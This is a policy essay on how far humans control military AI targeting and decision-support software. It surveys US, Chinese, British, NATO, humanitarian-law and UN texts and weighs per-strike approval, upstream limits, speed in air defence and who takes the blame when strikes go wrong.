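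A 2021 Pentagon memo that covers decision support sets out six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten military AI projects. Four of the ten officials it surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) also quotes the review's director, Alissa Czyz, who pointed out that the tenets are a memo and not a binding instruction. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how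 common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop a system, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's test office, which would have to test such systems under realistic conditions, faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut. The bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

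Suppliers have also tried to set limits. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. AP reports that Hegseth insisted on allowing any use the Pentagon considered lawful and sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and that Anthropic sued. Neither condition would have limited how many targets Anthropic's model could propose to an officer who approved each one.

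### China, Britain and NATO

Chinese officials have argued for human control in general terms while proposing a very narrow ban. In a 2022 working paper for the UN weapons talks in Geneva, China listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. It must be lethal, run without any human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and change its own behaviour beyond what people expect. Almost no army would want such a weapon, and the ban would not cover weapons with an off switch or any decision-support system. China's 2021 position paper on military AI is broader and calls for relevant weapon systems to stay under human control, but it does not specify what counts as human control.

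Commentators in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, make a fuller case for leaving the final decision to people. Besides insisting that only a human can bear responsibility for war, they argue that AI has no self-awareness, so commanders should plan and machines should carry out the plans. They also value a commander's ability to depart from the plan when an opportunity appears. Their arguments don't bind any PLA headquarters. They mainly concern who decides, and leave open how much a commander has to know when he accepts a machine's plan.

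British policy covers decision support more directly. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence adopted principles for all military AI and required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI throughout defence, including planning software. NATO's six principles of 2021 are similarly broad and include traceability and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the principles are short, and each member state decides how to apply them.

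### Humanitarian law and the UN

The laws of armed conflict apply to attacks whatever software an army uses. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its study of customary law, treats the duty to take feasible precautions as binding on every state.

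"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If the column is under fire, 90 seconds of checking may be all that is feasible. If the target is a parked vehicle that will still be there in the morning, the software's 119 other proposed strikes make it much harder to justify such a short check, since the headquarters set that pace and could have set a slower one. No treaty specifies a minimum review time, and courts have not yet settled how the duty applies when the pace of review depends on a machine.

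In 2021 the ICRC called for new treaty rules to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force without human intervention, so those proposals do not cover software that advises an officer. The ICRC has addressed such software separately, and argues that it should support human judgement rather than replace it.

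UN negotiations have been divided in the same way. A group of government experts in Geneva has drafted elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, under a mandate that ran until a treaty review conference in November 2026. Its working definition also requires that the weapon engage targets without human intervention. As of March 2026, there was still no internationally agreed definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In December 2024, the General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain as a whole. The resolution affirms that international law applies but adds no detailed duties.

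The REAIM summits, a series of intergovernmental meetings on responsible military AI, have explicitly addressed decision support. Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the 2024 summit in Seoul, but China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the declaration. Neither the United States nor China signed.

| Text | Legal force | Does it cover separate decision-support software? |
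|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding within the Pentagon | Not clearly |
| US responsible AI tenets (2021) | Guidance | Yes |
| US Senate committee draft (2026) | Draft bill | Partly |
| China's five-feature proposal (2022) | Negotiating position | No |
| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | Binding within the ministry | Yes |
| NATO principles (2021) | Political commitment | Yes, in general terms |
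| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 (1977) | Treaty law | Yes, when people use it to plan or decide an attack |
| ICRC proposals (2021) | Recommendation | No |
| UN draft elements in Geneva | Under negotiation | No |
| REAIM Blueprint (2024) | Non-binding | Yes |

Most of the detailed rules on autonomy cover weapons, and most of the texts that cover decision-support systems are guidance or general principles. The main exception is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds the people who plan or decide on an attack. It is also the hardest for a court to apply, because the court would need to know what a reviewer could have checked at the time.

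### The case for approving each strike

People who want a human to approve each lethal action argue that war requires judgement and that someone must be answerable for the result. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, makes both arguments from experience. In August 2009 he was leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, and had been in a firefight for twenty hours. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters in one direction, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He told his commander at once that it was his decision and his responsibility.

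Ramos argues that ground combat depends on working out what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. In his view, a program compares pixels with learned patterns without understanding any of this. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where the surroundings are less confusing.

His own case is better evidence that human decisions are accountable than that they are accurate. He had experienced men, several sources of information and the authority to wait, and he was still wrong. He concedes that software flagging contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. But because a human made the decision, everyone knew whose it was. His examples can't establish his claim that AI can never replace human judgement at close range, though nobody has shown in combat that it can.

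### The case for earlier control

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, reject approval of the final strike as the main safeguard. By the time an officer reviews a particular target, they argue, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets in ways that leave her little to decide. Requiring her to approve every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They therefore want commanders to build their intent and preferences into the software before the operation starts, so that these limit everything it does afterwards.

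Suppose the software sends tankers into a valley because drones reported that the hills were clear. An hour later, an officer receives a strike proposal and can protect the column only by firing or by turning it round on a narrow road. An earlier instruction to keep unescorted tankers out of valleys would have left her a better choice.

In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano rate systems from level 1 (assistive AI) to level 5 (highly autonomous AI). At the lower levels, an officer should question each output. At level 3, where software carries out limited tasks, they want enforced reviews instead of passive monitoring. At the top of the scale, people control the system mainly through design, testing and limits on use. Their proposed model, SYNTHComm, would adjust the level to the risk, keep records of decisions and require human approval at defined points of escalation.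 It would therefore keep some of the late approvals they criticise.

Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement so loosely that "upstream design authority" can satisfy it. An engineer who set the program's weights last year might count as involved in a strike she has never heard of. Control exercised in advance needs the same conditions as later approval, and a commander who signs off forty weights on the eve of an operation may not understand them or have time to test them. Turning his intent into goals is also error-prone, as the difference between delivering fuel and having full tanks showed. Annett and Giordano give reasons for their design but do not report a trial of it.

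Giordano and Annett (2026) suggest in *Controlling Command* that armies should authorise AI systems for combat if the systems give clear, explainable reasons for their actions. Clear reasons would help investigators. But in experiments, explanations have mostly failed to help people reject wrong advice, so an explainable system could still be dangerous.

Early limits and late approval work better together than either alone. Suppose the commander sets two rules before the column leaves. The software may not propose a strike within 300 metres of a marked civilian building, and it must hold any target that doesn't threaten the column until morning. If the first rule removes 60 of the 120 hourly proposals and the second removes 30, the three officers have six minutes for each of the remaining 30. Marking a building as civilian by mistake is a fairly safe error, because it prevents a strike. But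 the rules don't protect a school that is missing from the map, which is one reason to keep the officers.

### When waiting kills

The third position is that people die when approval is slow. A commentary in The Jerusalem Post argues that an interceptor facing a swarm of drones cannot send each decision back to a command centre. The commander would still set the mission, the rules of engagement, the conditions for aborting and the confidence the machine must reach before it acts. The commentary gives no data, but arithmetic supports it in this case. An attack drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers the last five kilometres in 100 seconds, so a five-minute review would end more than three minutes after the drone hit.

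The argument for automatic action is much weaker for planned strikes than for air defense. Someone on a list of suspects may be in the same building tomorrow, and waiting gives the staff time to learn who else lives there. An interceptor over open ground also risks fewer bystanders than a bomb on a house. Armies could therefore defend a column's airspace automatically and still require several minutes' review before striking buildings. Cases between these are harder, such as a rocket launcher that stands beside an apartment block and will move in four minutes.

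Writing for CSIS, Bondar and Mande make a different argument about delay. They say indefinite caution is not neutral, because Russia is fielding autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from each engagement. They propose experimenting now in American training exercises. Their argument is a good reason to test autonomous systems early, and it doesn't require shortening the review of real strikes.

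### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human tends to take the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that built it. Elish drew on cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts stressed operators' mistakes more than the systems that had confused them. Her case studies identify a pattern but do not measure how often it occurs.

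In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected her job, but Uber had also assigned her alone to watch a car that rarely needed her to intervene.

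The officer reviewing strikes could end up in a similar position. If she approves a strike on a tractor after a 90-second review, her name is on the decision. But the colonel who assigned three officers to review 120 proposals an hour had more influence over the result, and so perhaps did the engineer who never tested the program on farm vehicles. It may not be possible to convict any of them, because war crimes generally require intent, knowledge or something close to recklessness, and each may have acted in good faith.

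Some American texts do place responsibility higher up. Under the April doctrine, commanders remain responsible whatever automated tool they use. Annett, in *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, holds that faster tools do not make people less accountable for decisions in war. Taken literally, these principles would make the colonel answer for the workload, but an inquiry can apply them only if it can find out what the workload was.

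The records in the Senate draft would cover the data and logic behind each target. To judge an approval fairly, investigators would also need to know how long the officer had the case open, how many other cases were waiting, what information the screen left out, and what had happened to officers who refused to approve targets. Without those details, a log of the software's reasons and the officer's approval would make the officer look like the obvious person to blame.
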